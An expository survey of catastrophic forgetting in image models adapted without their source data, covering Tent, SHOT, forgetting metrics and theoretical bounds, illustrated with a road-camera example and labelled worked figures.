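# Catastrophic forgetting in pre-trained models adapted without their training data

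## The setting, and how the loss on the source domain is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in a neural network's performance on old data after it trains on new data. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described how networks that learned one task after another tended to lose the earlier ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, find it in many other areas, including reinforcement learning, generative models and domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. The usual defence is replay, which mixes some of the old data in with the new, but whoever adjusts a model often does not have the old data.

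Suppose a company runs a road camera whose model recognises vehicles, pedestrians and signs. The model was trained on summer pictures, which are its source domain, and the model as delivered is the source model. Winter is the target domain. Snow and low light change how everything looks, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. The company lets the model adapt itself to unlabelled winter pictures, and by February it copes well with snow. In June it has to handle summer pictures again. *Generalized Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same example, a city recognition system that should work in all four seasons after adapting to them in turn. Summer-like pictures can also appear before June, since a mild, clear day in January looks a good deal like the training data.

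The company may not have the summer pictures because it has no right to them. Medical and facial images are the standard example of data that an outside party cannot see. Copyright can also prevent access, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes, or the supplier may sell the model and keep the data. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) adds that storing, sending and retraining on large datasets takes resources. Size alone can be reason enough to share only the model. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) reports that the training images of VisDA, a benchmark that pairs synthetic pictures with real ones, take up 7,884.8 megabytes, while a model trained on them takes up 172.6.

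The company could keep a copy of the summer model and switch back to it, but it would then need a way to decide which model gets each picture. In *CoSDA*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that the information needed to make this choice is hard to obtain for every input, and that the number of models grows with each new domain. Much of the research therefore aims for one model that handles old and new inputs together.

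### Four ways to adapt without the source data

The company's options depend on whether it has labels, a complete set of winter pictures, and time to go through them more than once.

| Setting | Labels on the new data | Whole target set at hand | Several passes | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | fixed |
| Source-free domain adaptation | no | yes | yes | fixed |
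| Test-time adaptation | no | no, batches arrive in turn | no | fixed |
| Continual test-time adaptation | no | no, batches arrive in turn | no | keeps changing |

In supervised fine-tuning, the company pays people to label winter pictures and trains the model on them. In source-free domain adaptation, it trains the model on unlabelled winter pictures, for example for twenty passes, before shipping it. In test-time adaptation, the camera updates its model on the road, using each batch of pictures once while also producing answers. Continual test-time adaptation does not assume that winter conditions stay the same. Rain may give way to fog and then snow without any signal to the model, which carries forward all its earlier updates.

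The names of these settings vary across the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) treats source-free domain adaptation as a kind of test-time adaptation and points out that an online method can also run for several passes. It also describes a variant that adapts to each batch independently. Because this variant carries nothing forward between batches, it cannot accumulate forgetting or gradually improve on a target domain such as snow.

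Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, describe the standard test of the continual setting. On the small-image benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the model works through fifteen kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and fog, with 10,000 pictures of each and an abrupt switch between them. Later benchmarks make the change gradual, vary its timing or bring old conditions back. Maharana and colleagues also distinguish this kind of forgetting from that in ordinary continual learning, where a model learns a series of labelled tasks and may lose the earlier ones. In test-time adaptation, the source model holds all the prior knowledge before the first test picture arrives, and adapting it can destroy the general competence that its makers checked before they released it.

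### Tent and SHOT

Without labels, the model has to learn from its own outputs, most simply by entropy minimisation. A classifier gives each class a probability p, and the entropy of its answer is E = −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. An even split between two classes has entropy 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so lowering E makes the model more confident. The hope is that confident answers are usually right, and *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2020) found that error on corrupted images was lower where entropy was lower.

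Pseudo-labelling goes a step further by treating the model's own best guess as the true answer and training on it. Liang, Hu and Feng show how this can go wrong. A picture whose correct class is the second of five might get the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The pseudo-label is then the first class, and training makes the model more confident in its mistake.

Batch normalisation matters because its stored statistics capture much of what distinguishes one domain from another. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which transform each channel x of their input into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training the network stores running values of the mean and variance, called the normalisation statistics, which here describe summer scenes. Snow scenes produce different averages inside the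 network, so the summer statistics rescale winter pictures wrongly. Once the statistics have been adapted to winter, the same problem affects summer pictures.

Tent, the basic online method, adapts these layers. It discards the stored source statistics and freezes every weight except the scales (γ) and shifts (β), which make up less than one per cent of the parameters. For each batch, Tent computes new means and variances, makes its predictions, measures their entropy, and takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower it. The predictions are made before this step, so it helps only from the next batch onward. Wang, Shelhamer and their colleagues update so few parameters because, without the source data, the model's parameters are the only remaining representation of the source domain, and changing them freely could pull the model away from what it learned in training.

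SHOT, the method of Liang, Hu and Feng, is the basic offline counterpart. It splits the network into an encoder that turns a picture into a list of features and a classifier that turns features into a class. The classifier stays frozen, while the encoder trains over the whole target set until its winter features suit a classifier built for summer ones. The training loss has three terms. The first penalises high entropy in each prediction, and the second rewards predictions that spread over all the classes across the whole set. The third is a pseudo-label term, which addresses the problem above by letting a picture that the classifier misreads get its label from the pictures it resembles. For each class, SHOT averages the features of all target pictures, weighting each picture by the probability the model gives it for that class. It then relabels every picture by the nearest of these class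 centres, recomputes the centres from the new labels and assigns the labels once more.

Freezing the classifier does not protect accuracy on summer pictures, because they pass through the same encoder and no term in the loss depends on them. Training can therefore change the encoder in any way that lowers the loss on winter pictures.

### Putting a number on the loss

Studies that measure accuracy only on the target domain can miss forgetting. *AcTTA* (2026) observes that this is typical of work on test-time adaptation, and argues for testing performance on the source domain as well. That test needs labelled source images that were not used in training, which researchers have even though the imagined company does not. Yang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained their source model on 80 per cent of the source images in Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles,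 and kept the rest for testing.

Suppose the road camera adapts first to autumn and then to winter, and the researchers test it on all three seasons at each stage. The figures are invented.

| Accuracy (%) on → | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| After adapting to autumn | 84 | 80 | 55 |
| After adapting to winter | 70 | 72 | 75 |

The simplest measure is the source accuracy drop, which is accuracy on source test data before adaptation minus accuracy after it. Here it is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. It does not include what the model gained from adaptation.

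The harmonic mean, H = 2ST/(S + T), combines source accuracy S and target accuracy T in one figure. Yang, Wang and colleagues brought it into this setting, and *Unified Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2024) follows them. With winter as the target, the source model scores 2 × 90 × 50 / 140 = 64.3, and the adapted model scores 2 × 70 × 75 / 145 = 72.4. For a given average of S and T, H falls as the gap between them grows. A model with 95 per cent on summer and 50 on winter has the same ordinary average as the adapted one, 72.5, but its H is only 65.5. Adaptation raised H by eight points even though it lowered summer accuracy by twenty. H can rise despite heavy forgetting, so a reader needs S and T separately.

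For a sequence of domains the usual measure is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined for labelled tasks. Write R(i, j) for accuracy on domain j after the model has finished learning domain i, and let N be the number of domains. Then

BWT = [ Σ ( R(N, i) − R(i, i) ) ] / (N − 1), with i running from 1 to N − 1.

Each term compares the final accuracy on a domain with the accuracy just after the model learned it. Summer contributes 70 − 90 = −20 and autumn 72 − 80 = −8, so backward transfer is −14. A study that counted only the target domains would leave summer out and report −8 for the same model. Papers also differ in notation and definition. Feng, Yang and colleagues write the two indices in the opposite order and give the range as −100 to 0, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow positive values for a model that improves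 on old tasks as it learns new ones. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) subtracts current accuracy from the best accuracy the model reached on a domain. For the table above, this also averages 14, with the sign reversed. But if summer accuracy had risen to 92 after the autumn stage, the summer loss would be 22 by that measure and still 20 by backward transfer.

A camera that never adapts also does well on backward transfer. It keeps its accuracies of 90, 70 and 50, so its backward transfer is 0, which means no forgetting. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a method that holds back learning on the current task can score well on this measure and still end with low accuracy. Partly for this reason, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also report average final accuracy, and prefer the model with better transfer only when the averages are close. The adapted camera averages 72.3 over the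 three seasons, and the frozen one averages 70.

### Three meanings of "source accuracy after adaptation"

The 70 in the summer column depends on the choice of test protocol. Suppose the researchers test the winter-adapted camera on summer pictures under three protocols.

In the strictest test, the model keeps the weights and normalisation statistics it had after adapting to winter images, and the camera's model scores 70 per cent on clear-sky images. These are the conditions a single clear-sky picture would meet if it arrived in the middle of a snowy week.

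Alternatively, they leave the weights alone but restore the normalisation layers' summer statistics, either from a stored copy or by running unlabelled summer pictures through the network. If accuracy rises to 74, four of the twenty lost points came from wrong rescaling and the other sixteen from the weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues ran this check on their own method, which had lost 2.1 points on Office-Home and 9.2 on VisDA. Restoring the statistics recovered 0.7 and 1.6 points, so most of the loss had another cause.

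Researchers can also let the camera adapt again, on unlabelled summer pictures, and score it as it goes. Its accuracy might now reach 85%. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measures accuracy on clean images in this way. This is a fair test for summer weather that lasts for weeks, but a poor one for a single clear day in January, which gives the camera little time to adapt back. The paper's baseline is a source model that also runs Tent on the clean images, so both accuracies in the subtraction include adaptation.

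The same camera has therefore lost 20, 16 or 5 points on summer, depending on the protocol. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing figures from papers that use different protocols is not very informative. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) notes that the field has paid little attention to a standard procedure, and leaves open whether testers should update the statistics on source data before they measure.

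The first two protocols are nearly the same for Tent. Tent always computes its statistics from the current batch, so a batch of only summer pictures gets summer statistics with no need to restore them. A mixed batch differs because its summer and snow pictures share a mean and variance.

Tests also differ in whether they supply a domain label, which identifies the domain each input comes from. Some methods keep separate settings for each domain, such as summer and winter, and need to know which to apply. Yang, Wang and colleagues report results both with the true label and with an estimate from a small classifier, which they train on a few stored images, one per class and domain on Office-Home. Using the estimate lowers H by about a point on that dataset. It also requires keeping a little source data, which the term "source-free" sometimes allows in this literature.

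### Forgetting, error accumulation and collapse

Low accuracy on summer after adaptation need not mean that the model forgot summer in particular. Two other failures produce the same number.

Error accumulation is the build-up of the model's own mistakes. The camera's model classifies a snow-covered stop sign as a yield sign, trains on that label, and becomes more likely to misclassify the next one. This can happen within a single unchanging winter, and it directly lowers winter accuracy. Forgetting can happen even when every training label is correct. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks with true labels on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network trained on the tasks in sequence had a backward transfer of −8 points after one pass through each task and −40 after five, so training longer on each new task worsened the forgetting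 of old ones. In unlabelled adaptation, error accumulation and forgetting usually occur together, which is why Maharana and colleagues list them as separate risks.

Model collapse is an end state in which the adapted model predicts only one or a few classes, whatever the image. Entropy minimisation allows this because a model that always answers "car" with total certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Wang and Shelhamer's team knew of this shortcut and meant to block it by optimising whole batches over shared parameters. SHOT blocks it more explicitly with a variety term, which for K classes equals −ln K when the predictions spread evenly and 0 when they all fall on one class. With ten classes, the entropy and variety terms therefore sum to about −2.3 for confident, evenly spread predictions and 0 for confident, identical ones.

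Collapse ruins accuracy on every domain, so measuring accuracy on the current target as well as the source helps distinguish it from forgetting. If the camera's accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent on summer images and stands at 75 per cent on winter images, it has gained accuracy on winter at the expense of summer. If both have fallen to what a constant answer would score, the model has collapsed, and it is misleading to say that it forgot summer. Niu and colleagues saw this when they ran Tent without ever resetting the model on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of a standard image set with a thousand object classes. Accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly after the first three kinds of corruption and eventually reached 0 per cent. Some papers use "collapse" more loosely, for any adapted model that does worse than the unadapted one. By that definition, a camera with 45 per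 cent accuracy on winter images would have collapsed, although it can still tell a car from a pedestrian.

A model that has only drifted towards winter pictures may recover when it adapts to summer pictures again. A fully collapsed model will not recover through entropy minimisation, because the gradient of the entropy vanishes as the predictions approach certainty. Its owner has to restore the stored source weights.

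## Theory: why learning new data raises error on old data

Adapting the road camera's model to winter changes weights that it also uses for summer pictures. A standard expansion of the source loss shows what determines how much the loss on summer pictures rises.

Let θ₀ be the weights of the source model, δ the change that adaptation makes to them, and L the source loss, meaning the average error on source data measured with true labels. For a small change, a Taylor expansion gives

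L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g is the gradient, or slope, of L at θ₀. The Hessian matrix H holds the second derivatives of L, which describe its curvature, or how fast the slope changes in each direction. Source training stops close to a minimum of L, where the slope is nearly zero, so the middle term is small. At a minimum the last term cannot be negative. If the change has length ‖δ‖ and the curvature in its direction is c, the source loss rises by about ½c‖δ‖². Doubling the length of the change quadruples this rise, and a change in a flat direction causes none. Almost any move away from a minimum raises the loss, so forgetting does not require any conflict between summer and winter.

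*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) uses this to show that the rise is at most ½λ‖δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. The bound is usually loose because a real update seldom points along that direction. The paper also separates the two factors by training networks on two versions of a handwritten-digit task, with or without settings that lead to flatter minima, such as dropout and a decaying learning rate. Forgetting was 1.6 when both tasks used these settings, 4.8 when only the first did, 12.5 when only the second did, and 19.4 when neither did. The settings for the first task mattered more, which is a problem for the camera's owner, who controls only δ because the supplier fixed the curvature before delivery.

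Forgetting depends on both the size and the direction of δ. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the forgetting from a single fine-tuning step by a term proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, so steps on data the model fits badly risk the most forgetting. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) attributes the apparent stability of entropy minimisation to low learning rates, which keep each step short. The Fisher regulariser, discussed later, penalises movement in directions where the curvature is high. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that forgetting of a fixed first task varied a lot with the choice of second task. This is evidence against predicting forgetting from curvature alone, but it is consistent with the full expansion because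 the second task determines δ.

Successive updates also interact. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) writes out the expansion for a series of changes and obtains cross terms between them. Suppose the curvature is 2 in some direction, so that a move of d raises the loss by d². A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. A second move of 0.1 in the same direction raises it by another 0.03, three times as much as the first. A second move of 0.1 in the opposite direction instead returns the loss to its original value.

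### Where the expansion breaks down

The slope is negligible only if the source model has learned its task well. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small networks that learned two labelled tasks in turn. Where accuracy on the old tasks averaged 97 to 99 per cent, the leftover gradient on the old task was 2 to 7 per cent of the size of the new task's gradient. For a small convolutional network that reached only 78 per cent, the figure was 94 per cent in the setting where it forgot slowly, and the slope accounted for 57 per cent of the early damage. The direction of the slope therefore matters when the source model is poorly trained, and an update in the right direction can even lower the source loss.

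The expansion is also local. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it can be arbitrarily bad when the function is nonlinear and the parameters change a lot, and they rely on evidence that large networks have well-behaved losses near their minima. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) found that a linear approximation that accurately described a model's response to small updates still failed to predict forgetting over a whole fine-tuning run. The expansion explains why harm occurs and which quantities increase it, but it does not reliably forecast the accuracy that remains after thousands of updates.

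### A model with two weights

A linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates both factors. The source domain contains one example, with input (1, 0) and label 1, so the squared source error is (w₁ − 1)². Training from zero weights gives (1, 0). Suppose the weights (1, 1) give the right answer in every domain.

The target domain also contains one example. Its input is (cos t, sin t), a unit vector at angle t to the source input, and its true label is cos t + sin t. Adaptation uses the true label here to keep the effect of missing labels separate.

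1. The source model predicts cos t, which is too low by sin t.
2. Gradient descent moves the weights along the direction of the input until the prediction is right. The weights become (1 + sin t cos t, sin² t).
3. The prediction for the source example is now 1 + sin t cos t instead of 1. The squared source error is sin² t cos² t, which equals ¼ sin²(2t).

| Angle t | Length of the weight change | Source curvature along it | Source error afterwards |
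|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each entry in the last column is half the curvature along the move times its squared length, which is exact because the source loss is quadratic. A target close to the source needs only a small move. A target at a right angle needs a large move, but in a direction where the source loss is flat. The source error is therefore largest in between, at 45 degrees. The bound ½λ‖δ‖² does not reflect this peak. At 80 degrees it gives 0.97, while the true error is 0.03.

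*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) derives a tight upper bound on forgetting, with the same dependence on angle, for any two linear tasks that share a solution. The bound is half as large because the paper averages the error over both tasks, and the model fits the second one perfectly.

Now suppose there are two target domains, B and C, which could represent autumn and winter. Inputs in B lie along (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees to the source, and inputs in C lie along (0, 1), at 90 degrees. The weights (1, 1) still solve all three domains.

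- **B, then C.** Fitting B moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Fitting C changes only the second weight and gives (1.5, 1). The source error is 0.25.
- **C, then B.** Fitting C moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1). These weights already fit B, so nothing more changes. The source error is 0.

Both orders use the same data and method, and one solution fits all the data, but only one order reaches it. Going through B and C again after the bad order gives (1.25, 1), and each further round halves the remaining distance to that solution. Repetition undoes the forgetting without source data, but only because the labels are correct and a common solution exists.

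Kwapong gives a formula for how task order changes the final weights. After one gradient step of size η on each task, the weights from training on B then C minus those from training on C then B are approximately η²(H_C g_B − H_B g_C), where g and H are each task's gradient and Hessian. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, a step of size 1 fits each task completely. The gradients at (1, 0) are (−0.5, −0.5) for B and (0, −1) for C, so the formula gives (0.5, 0), which is exactly the difference between the final weights (1.5, 1) and (1, 1).

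Real training takes hundreds of steps, so Kwapong tested whether the one-step quantity could still predict which runs would forget most. The prediction used only the first 5 per cent of training on the new task and a stored summary of the old task, with no old data. When the old task was well learned and forgetting was slow, the rank correlation with eventual forgetting was 0.70 to 0.81. When forgetting was fast, on features of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation fell to 0.46. Recomputing the same quantity from old data at the current weights gave 0.81. The stored summary described the loss only near the old weights, which the network had already left.

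### What missing labels add

In the two-weight model each step at least fits the target correctly. Without labels, a step can raise the error on both domains. Suppose the camera has to choose between "stop sign" and "yield sign". Let z be its score for "yield" minus its score for "stop", so that the probability of "yield" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is E = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

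dE/dz = −z·p(1 − p).

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, which adds a positive multiple of z to z. The class that is ahead therefore moves further ahead, whether or not it is correct.

In this example, z = 0.5 for the earlier snow-covered stop sign, which the source model misreads as a yield sign. The table shows descent steps of size 1 applied directly to z.

| Steps | z | Probability of "yield" | Entropy | Loss under the true label |
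|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 2.48 |

Entropy falls at every step while the true loss rises. A step of the same size with the correct label would have lowered z to −0.12 and made "stop" the leading answer. The push toward the wrong answer also grows as the model becomes more confident in it, until its probability reaches about 0.82, and then weakens.

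The same pattern holds with more classes. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the general gradient, which implies that a descent step raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−E) and lowers the rest. For the earlier five-class picture with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that threshold is 0.24. A step of size 1 raises the score of the correct second class by 0.06, but it raises the score of the wrong first class by 0.20.

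Mistakes on winter pictures can cause mistakes on summer pictures because the model uses the same weights for both. Suppose the score is linear, z = w·x, all inputs have length 1, and the snowy stop sign has a dot product of 0.8 with a summer picture of the same sign. The source model classifies the summer picture correctly, with z = −1 and 73 per cent confidence. Each entropy step adds a multiple of the snowy picture to w, so the summer score rises by 0.8 times as much as the snowy one. Over the ten steps in the table, the snowy score rises by 1.89 and the summer score by 1.51, to 0.51. The adapted model now classifies the clear summer sign as a yield sign with 63 per cent confidence. If the source model had classified the snowy sign correctly, the entropy steps would have strengthened the correct answer for both pictures.

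The model's starting accuracy on the target domain matters a great deal, and so does the pattern of its errors. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a shift in the data can merge the feature clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways a model can lower entropy without learning anything useful. The first is to scale up all its scores. With two classes, doubling the gap z between their scores from 1 to 2 cuts the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37 and changes no prediction. The second is to shift every score towards one dominant class, which leads to collapse.

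Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed that mechanism in a very simple classifier. The inputs are single numbers from two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. The classifier starts with the correct mean and variance for each class, assigns pseudo-labels to new inputs, and moves its estimate for each class slightly towards the inputs given that label. The key quantity is ε, the share of inputs pseudo-labelled 0 that belong to class 1.

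If the true means are 0 and 4, the classes are equally common and ε stays at 0.1, the inputs labelled 0 have an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The estimated mean of class 0 drifts to 0.4 and stops, so the classifier is slightly wrong but stable. Collapse happens only if ε keeps rising. Hoang and colleagues prove that the classifier ends up assigning everything to class 0 exactly when ε rises to the true share of class 1, here 0.5. At that point the estimate for class 0 has a mean of 2 and covers all the data. They also show that the estimate keeps moving towards the other class as long as ε exceeds 1 − d/D, where d is its current distance from the other class's true mean and D is the distance between the two true means. They created the errors artificially, by flipping correct pseudo-labels, so their analysis shows the effect of a growing error rate but not how quickly a real network's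 error rate grows.

Pseudo-labels can help under more favourable conditions. Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, combine the confident predictions that successive versions of a model make for the same input. If those predictions are right more than half the time on average, the upper bound on the chance that the combined label is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of predictions. With fifty predictions, the bound is about 0.04 at an average accuracy of 80 per cent, but 0.64 at 60 per cent. The proof treats errors at different stages as independent, which is a strong assumption because each version trains on labels from the one before. They also prove a convergence guarantee, but only for a linear classifier.

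### Bounds for linear regression

The most complete theory of forgetting covers sequences of labelled linear tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues assume that each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, that training on each task runs to convergence, and that some set of weights w* solves every task. Fitting a task then moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, so the distance to w* never grows. Error on earlier tasks can still rise. In the two-weight example, fitting B shortens the distance to (1, 1) from 1 to 0.71 but raises the source error from 0 to 0.25.

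If data can arrive in any order, a model can forget almost everything it learned earlier. This can happen through gradual change, for example when the target input turns from 0 to 90 degrees in equal steps and the model fits each step perfectly before the next.

| Steps from 0° to 90° | Final source error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.97 |

Each small step barely shortens the remaining gap to w* but rotates it, until the gap points in the one direction that affects the source prediction. After ninety steps of one degree, the model predicts 1.99 for a source example whose label is 1, even though every label was correct and one solution fit all the tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues also use a succession of similar tasks to prove that the worst-case forgetting in a single pass approaches its maximum as the number of tasks grows. They place most of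 the tasks near the first one, so that forgetting averaged over all earlier tasks is also high.

Forgetting does fade when the tasks recur in a fixed cycle. They prove that after k steps, each training on one of T tasks, the worst-case error on earlier tasks is at most T²/√k, provided there have been more than T full cycles. If the tasks are the four seasons, this bound is 16/√k, which falls below 0.1 only after 25,600 seasons. The true worst case may be far lower, since their lower bound on it is T²/(24ek), where e is about 2.72.

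The guarantees are better when tasks come in random order. The 2022 bound on expected forgetting after k tasks is 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent examples per task. This is too large to be informative for a model with millions of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on d. It shows that fitting a linear task to convergence is equivalent to one gradient step on a modified loss, then applies the theory of stochastic gradient descent. The resulting bound shrinks as 1/k^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many tasks. A version of the bound holds when each task appears only once. Random order alone can therefore prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence of linear tasks.

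Later proofs quickly improved this rate. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) proves a rate of 1/t^(3/4) after t steps, so halving the bound takes about two and a half times as many steps. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves a rate close to 1/T after T steps, so halving the bound takes roughly twice as many. This result covers every smooth convex loss for which one solution fits all the data. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) attains 1/k by adding a regularisation term that strengthens over time, and no method can improve on that rate.

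Choosing the task order deliberately can work better or much worse than ordering tasks at random. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a greedy rule that always picks the task requiring the largest weight change. In the two-weight example, the rule picks C, which needs a change of 1, before B, which needs 0.71, and so finds the order that causes no forgetting. But Tsipory and colleagues also construct collections of tasks on which a single greedy pass leaves a large error however many tasks there are. Allowing the rule to repeat tasks removes this problem, and the error bound then shrinks as 1/k^(1/3).

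For the camera, a common solution plausibly exists, because a stop sign means the same thing in every season and a large network has spare capacity. The assumptions of true labels and training to convergence are less plausible for a deployed model.

### Bounds beyond linear regression

*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) drops the requirement of convergence. The learner passes once through n shuffled, labelled examples of each task. The loss must be convex, meaning it has no separate valleys. The paper's sharper result requires the loss to be strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ in every direction, and depends on a factor q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ, where γ is the step size. With γμ = 0.001, q drops below 1 after about 1,386 examples per task.

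More examples shrink the part of this bound that comes from differences between tasks, but the part that comes from noise in the updates grows in proportion to n and eventually dominates. In a small network that learned six versions of a digit task, backward transfer was +3.0 points with 1,500 examples per task, −7.3 with 2,500 and −15.6 with 5,000. This fits the noise term, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more updates make δ larger.

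The bound never falls as tasks become less similar. In the two-weight model, however, forgetting falls again beyond 45 degrees, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot capture such a peak. The bound also depends on task order. It is lower with similar tasks far apart when q is below 1, and with similar tasks close together when q is above 1 or the loss is merely convex. An order that minimises the bound may not minimise forgetting, although their small-network tests favoured keeping similar tasks together.

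Another difficulty is that they measure forgetting by how far the weights have moved from the old task's best weights, not by how much accuracy fell. This distance can rank two updates in the wrong order. In the two-weight example, whose loss is convex but not strongly convex, fitting C moves the weights a squared distance of 1 from (1, 0) without raising the error on the source, while fitting B moves them a squared distance of only 0.5 but causes an error of 0.25.

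Results for linear models do not always carry over to neural networks, which are not convex. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues proved that forgetting always falls to zero when training alternates between two linear tasks. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) constructs a four-parameter model, built from squared weights, that never stops forgetting when it alternates between two tasks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives bounds for non-convex losses, but they assume limits on how steep the loss is and how fast its slope can change. According to the paper's conclusion, these assumptions may be restrictive in practice.

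A result by Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Unforgotten Domain-Invariant Representations for Online Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, comes closest to the camera's situation, because its target data arrive in small unlabelled batches. It bounds the model's total error on all the target batches so far by the sum of four terms:

- the current source error, multiplied by the number of batches;
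- the difference between source and target features at each step;
- the "generator discrepancy", which measures how far the current feature extractor has moved from each earlier one;
- the error that even the best single classifier would make on both domains, which they assume to be small.

The generator discrepancy represents forgetting. Freezing the feature extractor makes it zero but prevents the model from learning better features for the new domain, so the bound describes a trade-off without identifying the best compromise. The method also trains on labelled source data at every step to keep the source error low, which source-free adaptation cannot do. If the camera's source error rises from 5 to 25 per cent as a result, the bound on its average winter error, obtained by dividing the original bound by the number of batches, also rises by 20 percentage points.

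## Before-and-after tests of source accuracy

To measure how much a real network forgets, researchers test the source model on held-out labelled source images, adapt it to a target domain, and test it again on the same images. In 2021 Yang and colleagues noted that work on source-free domain adaptation had concentrated on the target domain. They ran the test on SHOT, the basic offline method.

### SHOT on VisDA and Office-Home

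VisDA's source domain has 152,000 synthetic images of twelve kinds of object, and its target domain has 55,000 real photographs of the same kinds. Office-Home has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Any style can be the source and any other the target, which makes twelve pairs. Yang and colleagues held out 10% of the source images for testing on VisDA and 20% on Office-Home.

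| Accuracy (%) | Source, before | Source, after | Target, before | Target, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 99.6 | 75.7 | 48.1 | 82.2 |
| Office-Home, mean of twelve pairs | 83.9 | 71.9 | 59.2 | 70.8 |

On VisDA, SHOT raised accuracy on the target domain (real photographs) by 34.1 points and lowered it on the source domain (synthetic images) by 23.9. On Office-Home, target accuracy rose by 11.6 points and source accuracy fell by 12.0. The net effect depends on the share s of future inputs that come from the source domain. On VisDA, adaptation changes overall accuracy by (1 − s) × 34.1 − s × 23.9 points, which is a gain as long as s is below 59 per cent. On Office-Home the limit is 49 per cent. The harmonic mean of source and target accuracy rose on both benchmarks, but it fell in two of the twelve Office-Home pairs (art to product pictures and art to photographs).

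The VisDA loss was very uneven across classes.

| Class | Source accuracy lost (points) | Change in target accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 64.4 | +32.8 |
| Motorcycle | 61.1 | +2.3 |
| Car | 51.8 | −25.7 |
| Train | 43.9 | +0.8 |
| Truck | 36.3 | +50.5 |
| Skateboard | 7.3 | +50.5 |
| Knife | 6.7 | +89.9 |
| Person | 5.6 | +54.6 |
| Horse | 5.5 | +30.9 |
| Bicycle | 2.6 | +70.2 |
| Plant | 0.8 | +25.8 |
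| Plane | 0.6 | +23.8 |

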